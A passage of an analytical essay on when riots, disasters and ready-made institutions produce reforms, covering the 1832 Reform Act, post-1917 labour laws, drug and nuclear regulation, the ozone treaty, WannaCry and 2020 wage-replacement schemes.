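The Swing riots fell between two general elections. In the summer of 1830 the Tories were in office. They had governed for most of the previous quarter-century and opposed any change to the voting system. Earl Grey's Whigs, who favoured a moderate reform, formed a government that November, when the riots were at their height. Their reform bill passed the Commons by 302 votes to 301 in March 1831. It then ran into trouble in committee, and Grey called an election that was in effect a referendum on it. In the English seats, the share won by the Whigs and their Radical allies rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent.

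In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck asked how much of this shift was due to the riots. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Most constituencies were small market towns surrounded by farmland, where a voter might know somebody whose barn had burned. The comparison accounts for how each constituency had voted in 1826 and how its MPs had voted on an earlier reform proposal.

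| Method | Estimated effect of nearby riots | Whig share of English seats in 1831 without the riots |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | 0.47 percentage points per riot | Just over 51% |
| Matching similar constituencies | About 14 points where there was more than one riot | About 46% |
| Travel time as an instrument | 2.53 points per riot | About 33% |

The last column, a rough calculation from Aidt and Franck's averages, only partly supports their conclusion that the Whigs would not have won their majority without the riots. The second and third methods support it, but under the first the Whigs would still have won narrowly, at least in England. Aidt and Franck say that the simple regression explains about half of the swing to the Whigs, but by their own figures it explains 5.2 of 13.7 points, or about 38%.

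The third method deals with the possibility that riots happened to break out where opinion was already moving. The riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent as labourers saw or heard of their neighbours' riots, so Aidt and Franck used the number of days it took to walk from Sevenoaks to each constituency to predict how many riots it would have. This works only if distance from Sevenoaks affected the vote through the riots alone, but Sevenoaks is close to London, which could have affected the vote in other ways. They allowed for each place's links to London, and found that distance had no relation to the result in 1830, before the riots. But when they also included latitude and longitude, walking time predicted riots too weakly to give reliable estimates at the 10-kilometre radius. The estimated effect also seems too large, since it implies that the Whigs would have won only a third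 of the seats without the riots.

Other checks support the finding that the riots had some effect. Nearby riots did not predict the election results of 1826, 1830 or 1835. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away made no difference in 1831, which suggests that voters responded to what had happened near them.

The House of Lords rejected the next version of the bill in October 1831. Grey resigned in May 1832 after another defeat there, and unrest broke out in the industrial towns. The Tories failed to form a government, and the King promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill. It became law on 7 June 1832, 22 months after the first riot. Aidt and Franck count five points at which the bill could have failed, but their evidence covers only the election. The riots do not explain why the Whigs wanted reform, since Grey had been committed to it for years.

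### Who gained from the Reform Act

The Great Reform Act gave the vote to men who occupied property worth £10 a year in the towns, and to tenants who paid £50 a year in the counties. It also moved seats to the growing industrial cities. The electorate rose from 2 or 3 per cent of the English population to between 4 and 6 per cent. Farm labourers did not get the vote, and Parliament did not compensate them for lost winter work. The Whig government had sent troops against them with the tacit support of the Tories, and special courts had passed 252 death sentences, of which the authorities carried out 19. Two years after the Act, the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher. Most farm labourers first voted after the reform of 1884.

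This outcome fits poorly with the simplest version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the people who threaten revolution get the vote. Aidt and Franck argue that voters feared an alliance between the labourers and middle-class critics more than they feared the labourers alone. Radical speakers in London had taken up the rioters' cause, and in July 1830 a revolution in Paris had overthrown the French king. A limited reform would satisfy the middle-class critics, who might otherwise have led the poor. Working-class radicals understood this. In November 1831 a writer in the *Poor Man's Guardian* compared the government to a rich man who owes twenty men a sovereign each, pays the five most influential in full, and asks them to keep the other fifteen away.

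Politicians' own views of the danger are harder to establish. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Grey as saying that his reform's purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne 2024) traces the words to a speech of 22 November 1830 and argues that by "revolution" Grey meant sweeping electoral change, such as votes for all men. Osborne's reading is the more natural one, because Grey contrasts people who want reform with people who want revolution in the same passage. The statistical evidence does not depend on the quotation, but it cannot show what voters were thinking either.

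Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, offer a different motive that would fit much of the same evidence. Landowners had long kept order at their own expense through part-time volunteer cavalry, and had refused to fund a professional police because they feared the King would control it. Riots made the old system expensive. The Whigs first put the Crown's civil spending under Parliament's control in 1831, then weakened the influence of the King and his allies over elections in 1832. In 1835 they gave towns elected councils and required them to set up police forces. In 81 boroughs that did so the following year, the police accounted for 23 per cent of the 1837 budget, which implies that total spending rose by about 30 per cent.

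On this account, the property owners who gained the vote were asked to pay for repression and given a say in how the money was spent. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the vote as a way to avoid conflict with the poor, whereas Cox and colleagues argue that it helped the state win such conflicts. A voter who had seen a barn burn in 1830 could have backed the Whigs for either reason, so counting the riots near each town cannot show which reason applied. Aidt and Franck tested a related idea, that voters rewarded the Whigs for putting down the riots. The Whigs did better in counties where courts had passed harsher sentences and worse in counties where the government had set up special courts, but accounting for these differences did not change the estimated effect of the riots. One difficulty for Cox and colleagues is that the 1835 law applied to towns, while the Swing riots were rural.

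### The Luddites and other protests that failed

England had seen machine-breaking before. From March 1811, stocking-knitters in Nottinghamshire smashed the frames their employers used to make cheap goods, and the movement spread to the croppers who finished woollen cloth in Yorkshire and to the weavers of Lancashire. The protesters took their name from another imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. In March 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men. A bill to protect the knitters' trade passed the Commons in 1812, but the Lords rejected it.

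Acemoglu and Robinson list the Luddite riots among the disturbances that led up to the 1832 Reform Act, along with the Peterloo massacre of 1819, when cavalry charged a crowd in Manchester that was calling for reform. If those events helped to cause the Act, it came 13 to 21 years after them. In the short run Parliament became more repressive, and four months after Peterloo it passed six acts that restricted public meetings and the radical press. The Chartists, who campaigned for votes for all men in the 1830s and 1840s, also got nothing at the time. When Lord John Russell proposed a modest extension of the vote in the 1850s, the Commons saw no need for one. The next Reform Act came in 1867, after an economic downturn and a riot in Hyde Park.

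The machine-breakers of 1811 and 1830 were treated much the same, but by 1830 the people who governed were divided. One party already had a plan for reform and expected to gain from it, and the rioters' violence made that plan look like the safer choice. In 1811 no party in a position to govern offered such a plan, and the government had plenty of soldiers because the country was at war with Napoleon.

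A few English cases cannot establish a rule. Elsewhere, alarm at events abroad has sometimes been enough to produce reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all adopted democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. A better test would compare many countries that faced the same alarm at the same time.

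### Fear of Bolshevism

Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022), in *Reforming to Survive*, argue that the Russian Revolution of November 1917 persuaded elites elsewhere that a workers' revolution was possible, and that elites who were more frightened granted more generous social policies. In their account, a threat is credible when an opposition movement is strong enough to revolt and believes in revolution, and the elite has clear signs of both.

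Rasmussen and Knutsen use invitations to the first congress of the Communist International, or Comintern, as a sign to governments that Moscow took their countries' radicals seriously. Moscow founded the Comintern in March 1919 to promote revolution abroad, and the Bolsheviks invited groups they considered revolutionary while avoiding moderate social democrats. *Online Appendices for Reforming to Survive* lists 28 countries, including Russia itself, whose parties or unions were invited. The main outcome is the legal normal working week for men in industry.

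Most estimates put the legal working week 6 to 10 hours shorter in the invited countries, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and changes common to all of them. In 1925 these countries also paid sickness benefit for 16 to 28 weeks longer and unemployment benefit for 6 to 8 weeks longer.

To estimate the effect on working hours, Rasmussen and Knutsen had to assign a limit to countries that had no law. They chose 72 hours a week, the limit in a French law of 1848. A country that passed its first 48-hour law therefore appears to have cut the week by 24 hours, even if most of its factories were already working 55. An average effect of 6 to 10 hours is about what would result if the threat led an extra quarter to two-fifths of the invited countries to pass such a law. This is a large effect on legislation, but the effect on the hours people worked was probably smaller. Britain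 and the United States count as having no limit, because unions and employers mostly settled hours there.

Moscow may also have invited radicals from countries that were already close to reform. Rasmussen and Knutsen therefore predicted which countries would receive invitations using an earlier event, a manifesto that radical socialists from 11 countries signed at Zimmerwald, Switzerland, in 1915. With this method, the estimated cut in the legal week rose to between 15 and 21 hours. But a labour movement that was radical in 1915 could have won shorter hours without the Comintern's help, so this evidence is not decisive. The link to social insurance is weaker, and remains clear only for unemployment and accidents when the comparison starts in 1914 and allows each country its own trend.

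The world war is the most obvious rival explanation, since it led governments to tax the rich and could have led them to reward workers too. But Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of the war, and all six adopted a working week of 48 hours or less in 1919. That argues against mass mobilisation as the only cause. These cases can't separate the effect of the fear of revolution from other influences, because all six countries received invitations, and the new International Labour Organization adopted a convention on the 48-hour week the same year.

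Norway's archives give a closer view of elites' motives. Its parliament had voted down an eight-hour day in 1909 and again in 1915. Radicals then took over the Labour Party, which joined the Comintern in 1919. Rasmussen and Knutsen, in *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, describe how the head of the main employers' federation conceded that it would have to give up some of its principles. Parliament passed the eight-hour day that year, along with social assistance and proportional representation. The previous electoral system had given the socialists far fewer seats than their share of the vote warranted. A leading Conservative, Fredrik Stang, presented the choice as electoral reform or civil war. In 1920 the Conservative prime minister drew up a line of succession in case of a coup.

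By 1923 the alarm had passed, and Norwegian politicians dropped the proposals they had not yet enacted. They did pass an old-age pension law that year, but no government put it into effect, and national pensions began only in 1936. Rulers behave this way in Acemoglu and Robinson's model once a threat fades.

The eight-hour day lasted, however, and countries that had faced a greater threat in 1919 still had shorter legal working hours at the end of the Cold War. Rasmussen and Knutsen's best explanation is that the Comintern left Communist parties behind, so the threat never fully disappeared. In the model's terms, *q* had risen, so people could believe that elites would keep a concession they might otherwise have withdrawn. This did not require extending the vote, which nearly all adults in Norway already had.

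| | Luddites | Swing rioters | Norwegian workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | March 1811 | August 1830 | 1909 (first eight-hour bill), or November 1917 (revolution in Russia) |
| Law | Death penalty for breaking frames, March 1812 | Great Reform Act, June 1832 | Eight-hour day, 1919 |
| Law clock | 1 year | 22 months | 10 years, or less than 2 |
| What the protesters got | Executions | Executions, and no vote until 1884 | Shorter hours and a fairer electoral system |

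### When governments concede and when they repress

Governments have often made concessions to some protesters while repressing others. Rasmussen and Knutsen found that elites after 1917 offered reforms to strengthen the moderate part of the labour movement while they repressed the radicals. The Whigs had done something similar when they gave votes to shopkeepers and sent troops against labourers. Protesters' gains seem to depend a good deal on whether the government wants to win them over. It had reason to win over Norwegian factory workers because moderates and radicals were competing for their loyalty, whereas nobody with power expected to need the support of English farm labourers.

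A failed revolution can leave workers with fewer gains than the fear of revolution alone. Communists took power in Hungary in March 1919 and lost it after 133 days. Rasmussen and Knutsen's list of reforms up to 1925 shows a general lack of reforms there, although Hungary had faced a more immediate danger of revolution than Norway. Groups in the United States were also invited to the Comintern's founding congress, but American radicals were weak. For the United States, the list shows immigration laws, including one aimed at anarchists, while for other countries it shows social insurance.

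Since most adults can now vote, protest may work by changing voters' minds as well as by frightening rulers. This is hard to establish because protests tend to happen where opinion is already changing. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam and colleagues, addresses this problem by using rain, which keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to politics. The paper compares places where it did and did not rain on 15 April 2009, the day of the first large rallies by the Tea Party, an American movement against taxes and government spending. Where it was dry, more people turned out, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively afterwards. The rallies were peaceful and gave members of Congress no reason to fear a revolution.

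Violence can have the opposite effect on voters. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, Omar Wasow found that counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats, by then the party more associated with civil rights. Using rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, Wasow estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election for Richard Nixon. Many voters frightened by the 1968 riots preferred Nixon, who had campaigned on law and order, whereas people frightened by riots in 1831 had a party of reform to vote for.

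## When a single disaster makes the harm visible

A disaster can alarm voters and legislators without anybody organising a protest. In the autumn of 1937 a new medicine killed about a hundred Americans in a few weeks, and the following summer Congress passed a drug law it had been arguing over since 1933. In most of the famous cases, somebody had likewise already written a bill or a set of guidelines, and the disaster affected when governments adopted it and what they added to it. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), by Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, calls it a commonplace among scholars that new regulation follows a crisis, a tragedy or a scandal, but the dates of these cases support this only in part.

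### What makes an event focus attention

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. Kingdon, who coined the term, also applied it to powerful symbols and to politicians' personal experiences, which Thomas Birkland (2018) argues was too broad. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, gives a narrower definition. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) breaks that definition into four parts. The event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals that harm is possible, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time.

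Each part removes an obstacle that delayed help for the weavers and limits on lead. A sudden harm has a date, so nobody can argue that it has always been there. If it falls on a particular place or group, the victims can be named. A single plant or product usually points to a cause and an owner, whereas the weavers' opponents could choose among five causes. If everybody hears the news at once, the firm has little time to settle on a reassuring account like the one the makers of leaded petrol gave.

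Birkland calls focusing events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will move a government, and many do not. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled some ten million gallons of oil in Alaska in March 1989, Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. School shootings also dominate the agenda, but they seldom change American law, because rival groups quickly offer competing accounts of the problem.

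Attention does not follow the number of victims either. DeLeo and colleagues counted how often six disease outbreaks came up in the Congressional Record in each quarter from 1995 to 2020. About eight more human cases of bird flu went with roughly a third more entries, while the 2009 swine flu, which made hundreds of thousands of people ill, had no statistically reliable effect. Six outbreaks are too few for precise estimates, but the result fits the second part of the definition, since people feared bird flu mainly for what it might become.

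### Two drug disasters and the bills that were waiting

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new and effective drug against streptococcal infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, then shipped 240 gallons. Doctors in Tulsa reported the first deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995) puts the death toll at 105, and many of the victims were children with sore throats.

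The law did not require safety testing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because Massengill had labeled it an "elixir", which implies alcohol, and it contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to act. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the medicine, and they recovered all but about six gallons.

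President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, eight and a half months after the first reports. But Senator Royal Copeland had introduced the original bill on 12 June 1933. The law professor David Cavers, who helped draft it, writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. The disagreement was over how strong it would be. The Senate passed versions in May 1935 and March 1937. The House passed one in June 1936, but the bill failed the next day in a dispute over which agency should regulate advertising.

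The deaths led Congress to add one important provision, which required a company to satisfy the government that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Senate passed this as a separate bill without debate, and the House folded it into the main one. Older disputes over other matters continued. In March 1938, five months after the deaths, Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which had resisted the stronger penalties that reformers wanted. That spring, apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, were still fighting to make it easier to challenge the residue limits in court.

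Cavers describes a law passed with little public pressure, unlike the usual story in which a tragedy rouses the public and the public forces legislators to act. Newspapers and radio stations reported the deaths widely, but the press, which earned a good deal from drug advertisements, largely ignored the bill. In five years the New York Times seems to have put the bill on its front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the law passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill. Legislators must have been more alarmed than voters, or found it awkward to oppose a safety test so soon after the deaths.

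Slower poisonings, which killed people one at a time in different towns, had not led Congress to pass a law. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, pointed out at the time that the drug dinitrophenol had been killing and blinding people for years, and that cinchophen, a remedy for rheumatism, had caused fatal liver damage.

The second disaster came from thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and that many doctors recommended for morning sickness. On 20 November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz announced that he suspected it was causing severe birth defects. Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey of the FDA had used the agency's 1938 powers to demand better evidence of safety. But its American maker had given 2.5 million tablets to doctors for loosely supervised trials, and 17 women who took them while pregnant later reported having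 babies with deformities.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. According to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, his main concerns were high prices and misleading advertising. By the summer of 1962 his bill was losing momentum, and Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide to revive the bill. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* describes the tip that reached the Washington Post that July. Both houses passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, with new safety provisions that the FDA had written. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, about twelve weeks after the Post's story.

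The scandal led Congress to pass several measures that had little to do with it. The law's best-known clause, for example, requires companies to prove that a drug works. This would not have stopped thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Kefauver's preferred answer to high prices, a clause that would have made companies license their patents to competitors, did not make it into the law.

Thalidomide also allows an unusually good comparison, because several countries faced the same disaster. It harmed some 5,000 children in West Germany. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* describes the country as lacking effective drug laws and its government as friendly to a very large industry. West Germany's 1961 drug act required little more than registration, and companies did not have to prove safety and effectiveness until a 1976 act required it.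 *Orphans in the Market* explains that Britain set up a committee in 1963 to which companies submitted drugs voluntarily. Parliament passed an act in 1968 that made licences compulsory, but *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* notes that it took effect only in 1971.

The United States, with 17 known cases, changed its law within a year of Lenz's warning, while West Germany, with 5,000, took about 15 years. The size of the harm cannot explain that difference. The United States had a drug agency with legal powers, a bill already in the Senate and a heroine in Kelsey. The law's critics argue that acting so quickly had a downside. The FDA's approvals fell from an average of 46 new drugs a year before the law to 16 in the following decade, although some of the missing drugs probably did not work.

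### Three reactors

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, made worse by operators' mistakes, melted part of a reactor core. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident.

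By December the nuclear industry had founded a body to inspect its plants and compare their performance. In August 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made adequate emergency plans a condition of running a reactor. However, AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that raised alarm about technologies, notes that before the accident American safety rules were already tightening and companies had cancelled many planned plants.

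Other governments studied the accident and revised their training, but they signed no treaty. The harm and the rules that needed fixing were both confined to one country. In 1984 and 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, did write voluntary guidelines on sending help after an accident and on warning neighbouring countries.

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government kept quiet, and the outside world learned of it two days later, when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. About 30 people died within three months, and the Soviet authorities moved some 116,000 people out of the area that year. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions. One obliges a country to warn others of an accident whose fallout may cross a border, and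 the other sets out how countries will help one another.

Five months is very quick for a treaty. The 1984–85 guidelines help to explain the speed, because the drafters could turn existing texts into binding ones. The Soviet Union was already a member of the IAEA, so nobody had to persuade it to join a new body during the Cold War. The conventions also required little of governments. Neither sets standards for building or running reactors safely, and governments adopted a treaty on that subject only in 1994, eight years after the explosion.

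In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, causing an accident with the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. Six months later the IAEA's members endorsed a non-binding action plan. Wind had blown most of the fallout over the Pacific, and treaties on early warning and emergency assistance already existed. The remaining task, making old reactors safer, was more expensive. Switzerland proposed requiring this in the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, but in 2015 the treaty's members agreed only to a non-binding declaration.

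Yet Fukushima led to a fast law in Germany, which the accident had not harmed. Parliament voted in June 2011 to close all the country's reactors, and the last ones shut in April 2023. A 2002 law had already set out a phase-out, but parliament had loosened it only months before the accident.

### The ozone hole

The ozone layer shields the earth from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would slowly destroy it. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but the chemical industry successfully opposed wider limits for several years. Then, in May 1985, British scientists published measurements showing that the ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen sharply every spring. Twenty-eight months later, in September 1987, 24 countries signed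 the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Later amendments turned this into a phase-out, and the world has now eliminated about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

Governments signed the Vienna Convention, the framework treaty on ozone, in March 1985, two months before the British scientists published, although AI Impacts also lists it as a result of the discovery. In it they promised research and cooperation but did not limit any gas. By the time the hole became famous, the negotiators already had a treaty to add limits to and a determined host, Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell substitutes and announced its support for international limits in 1986. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, helped persuade an American administration that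 disliked regulation to support them too.

Scientists had not yet proved what caused the ozone hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The research flights that tied the hole to CFCs took place in August and September 1987, and the first findings came out two weeks after the signing. The hole made the danger vivid, but the case for limits still rested on the 1974 theory that CFCs destroy ozone.

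### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry began locking computers and demanding payment to release them. It reached more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. More than a third of the trusts that run England's National Health Service were affected and had to cancel appointments and operations. That evening a security researcher found that registering a particular web domain would stop the spread. The policy institute Chatham House estimates the cost at £92 million to the health service and around $8 billion worldwide.

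The attack met Birkland's definition quite well, though it struck many places at once. Britain responded by centralising its handling of cyber crises and adding cyber risks to the work of its central emergency unit. In May 2018 it also imposed security duties on hospitals and other essential services, although these duties came from a 2016 European directive.

Very little international action followed the attack. Chatham House credits it with helping states clarify that hospitals are off limits, and attributes the lack of any agreement to the absence of an institution with jurisdiction. That doesn't fully explain it, because a group of government experts at the United Nations was already discussing how states should behave online. The group broke up without agreement in June 2017, a month after the attack. Microsoft had called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" that February, but governments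 had little wish to take it up. The United States and Britain blamed North Korean hackers for WannaCry, but the attackers had spread it with a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency.

### Which conditions the cases support

| Event | What already existed | Response | Law clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Theory from 1974, framework treaty | Montreal Protocol | 28 months |
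| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Rules already tightening | Emergency-planning rule | 17 months |
| *Exxon Valdez*, March 1989 | Deadlocked bills | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| Sulfanilamide, October 1937 | Bill from 1933 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | 8½ months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Guidelines of 1984–85 | Two conventions | 5 months |
| Thalidomide, July 1962 (US press) | Bill and hearings from 1959 | Drug amendments | 12 weeks |

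Five conditions could plausibly explain when a disaster leads to an international agreement: a respected institution with technical knowledge, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with compatible interests, and a ready solution. Some of these conditions fit the five international cases better than others.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Ozone hole | WannaCry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
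| Respected institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not until after signing | Yes, within months |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Slight | Yes | Yes |
| Compatible interests | Little need to act | Yes, on warning and help | No, on costly upgrades | Yes, by 1986 | No |
| Ready solution | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only a proposal |
| Binding agreement | None | 5 months | None | 28 months | None |

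A clear cause matters less than one might expect, since it was present in all three failures and missing from one of the two successes. The IAEA existed throughout, so an institution alone is not enough, but neither treaty came about without one. Harm crossed borders in both successes, but also in WannaCry, one of the failures. Whether governments had compatible interests matches the outcome in every case, but partly because it is easy to infer interests from the outcome. Whether a solution was ready matches almost as well and is easier to check, because drafts are dated.

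Chatham House compares WannaCry with the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, and proposes four factors. The first is framing, or whether people come to see an incident as a shared crisis. The others are concentrated and widely accepted authority, established pathways for turning decisions into action, and aligned incentives among the main actors. The last two largely match the institutions and interests in the table above.

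Concentrated authority explains these cases poorly. Nobody gained emergency powers after the sulfanilamide deaths or the thalidomide scandal, and the Montreal Protocol took two years of ordinary bargaining. Such authority probably matters more for emergency measures, such as the bank rescue of 2008, than for permanent rules. Framing did help at Three Mile Island, where the accident felt far worse than it was. But framing is hard to judge independently of the government's response, because people tend to say an incident was framed as a crisis when the government went on to treat it as one.

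Chatham House gives two other lists, which don't match the first. In one, it attributes the response to the 2008 financial crisis partly to harm that fell evenly on the major economies. In the other, it looks for events that hit all the major powers equally. Governments still agreed to the treaties after Chernobyl, though its fallout landed mostly on the Soviet Union and the rest of Europe. Only existing institutions appear in much the same form on all three lists.

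These cases are too few to prove a rule. Five conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the table covers five events. The events are also not independent, since the Chernobyl treaties drew on guidelines that the IAEA wrote after Three Mile Island. Most of the cases are famous, so the problem of missing cases applies here too, and researchers already knew the outcomes when they judged the conditions. Chatham House chose its three cases for their differences, which helps in finding ideas but is a poor way to test them.

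The thalidomide comparison is better evidence because it compares how different countries responded to the same event. Like the treaties, it suggests that having a workable text ready mattered. But West Germany also differed from the United States in other ways, including the political influence of its drug industry. Birkland's work on oil spills and earthquakes comes closer to a proper test, which would also have to include bills that were ready when no disaster occurred.

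### Slow harms and what can stand in for a disaster

A diffuse harm is not sudden or confined to one group, and firms or officials often know of it long before the public does, so it fails to meet most of Birkland's definition. DeLeo and colleagues sort events by how fast the evidence accumulates and how long the effects last. Most disasters that researchers have studied are fast and short, whereas lead in petrol and falling wages are slow and long. Evidence that accumulates slowly gives governments time to prepare, as when American policymakers revised the liability rules for vaccines after several years of bird flu cases. But it doesn't put pressure on anyone to act at a particular time.

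Thalidomide's harm was at first slow and scattered, with affected children born over several years in many countries. Lenz sent questionnaires to parents, and about a fifth of the mothers said they had taken the drug. When he asked about thalidomide by name, half said they had. Until he put the answers together, people did not see the thousands of cases as a single disaster.

New measurements have also made other slow harms visible. Nobody could name a person killed by the ozone hole, but it had a clear date of discovery and looked like a wound on a map. Patterson's estimate of lead in the air had a similar effect for leaded petrol, though after a longer delay. Round numbers can also draw attention to a harm. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that during the pandemic the public paid more attention to milestones such as the 100,000th death than to the daily count.

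Investigative reporting is the other common substitute for a single disaster. From 1932 the Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis to study the disease. One of its employees, Peter Buxtun, complained in 1966, but nothing changed. The Associated Press published the story in July 1972. Two years later, and 42 years after the study began, Congress passed the National Research Act, which led to ethics boards for research on human subjects.

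Reformers have also tried to stage an event. In 1933 the FDA assembled an exhibition of dangerous cosmetics and useless medicines, which a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors". One exhibit was Banbar, a harmless weed extract sold to diabetics, who could die if they took it instead of insulin. The exhibition gave campaigners good material, but most newspapers and large magazines stayed silent or hostile, whereas in 1906 the magazines had campaigned hard for the first food and drug law. *Eugenics and the Development of U.S. Food and Drug Law* (Kracov, 2022) quotes the economists Marc Law and Gary Libecap, who found that the crusading press influenced when the 1906 law passed.

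The most famous piece of that campaign was Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906. It described the lives of workers in Chicago's meat-packing plants, and Sinclair hoped it would convert readers to socialism. A few pages dealt with the filth that went into the meat, and sales of meat fell by half. President Theodore Roosevelt signed a meat inspection act and the Pure Food and Drug Act on 30 June, four months after publication, though the Senate had already passed its food and drug bill in February. The laws protected people who ate the meat but did nothing about the workers' wages or injuries.

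## When institutions and plans are already in place

Bills already waiting in Congress helped it pass laws faster after the sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's existing guidelines sped up the legal response to Chernobyl. Paying people takes more preparation than passing a law. An office needs legal authority, a record of who is entitled to payment and a way to send the money, and governments usually take years to put these in place.

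In the spring of 2020, many governments tried to replace the wages of people who could not work because of the pandemic. They started within days of one another, but some had much better systems for doing so. Covid-19 was a sudden shock, so comparing these governments shows how fast they could pay, not how soon they would notice a slow harm.

### Three ways to replace a wage

The World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March 2020, which is a convenient common starting date for measuring how long each country took to pass a law. Counting from 30 January, when the WHO declared an international emergency, would add 41 days to every country's total.

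Germany needed only to loosen a scheme it already had. Under short-time work, a firm in trouble cuts hours instead of staff, and the Federal Employment Agency replaces part of the lost pay. According to DW's *Short-time work a vital tool in Germany*, the scheme is several decades old and supported about 1.5 million workers in the 2008–09 crisis. Parliament passed an act on 13 March that let ministers change the rules by ordinance. Previously, a firm qualified only if at least a third of its workers were losing pay. Ministers lowered that threshold to 10 per cent, according to the law firm CMS. The ordinance came out on 27 March but, according to the German government's *Easier access to short-time work allowance*, applied from 1 March.

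Firms applied before the details were settled. BloombergQuint's *Germany Pays Workers to Stay Home to Avoid Mass Layoffs* reported 76,700 applications in the week to 20 March, compared with about 600 a week the year before. By the end of April, firms had applied on behalf of more than 10 million workers, about a fifth of the labour force, while unemployment had risen by less than 0.4 million, according to the IMF's *Kurzarbeit* (2020). Applications overstate use, because firms often register more workers than they put on short time. Krause and Kühn (2020), two labour lawyers, cite an estimate that the scheme made the fall in output about 45 per cent smaller, but the estimate dates from April 2020, so it must be largely a projection.

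Britain had no such scheme. On 20 March the Chancellor announced that the state would pay 80 per cent of the wages of employees on temporary leave (furlough), up to £2,500 a month. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act five days later, and the Treasury used it to direct the tax authority, HMRC, to run the scheme. HMRC's staff built the computer system in four weeks, although a major project normally takes them at least 18 months. The National Audit Office's *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, found that officials had planned for a pandemic only as a health problem. They drew on contingency plans for financial rescues, written after the 2008 crisis, and on lessons German officials had shared.

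HMRC also had employers' payroll returns, which showed who worked where and for how much. It paid only for people already in its records, which kept claims simple and made some kinds of fraud much harder.

The United States had run unemployment insurance through separate state agencies since the 1930s. The CARES Act, signed on 27 March, gave those agencies three new programmes to run. One added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit. Another covered the self-employed and others who did not normally qualify, and the third gave 13 more weeks to people who had used up their state benefits.

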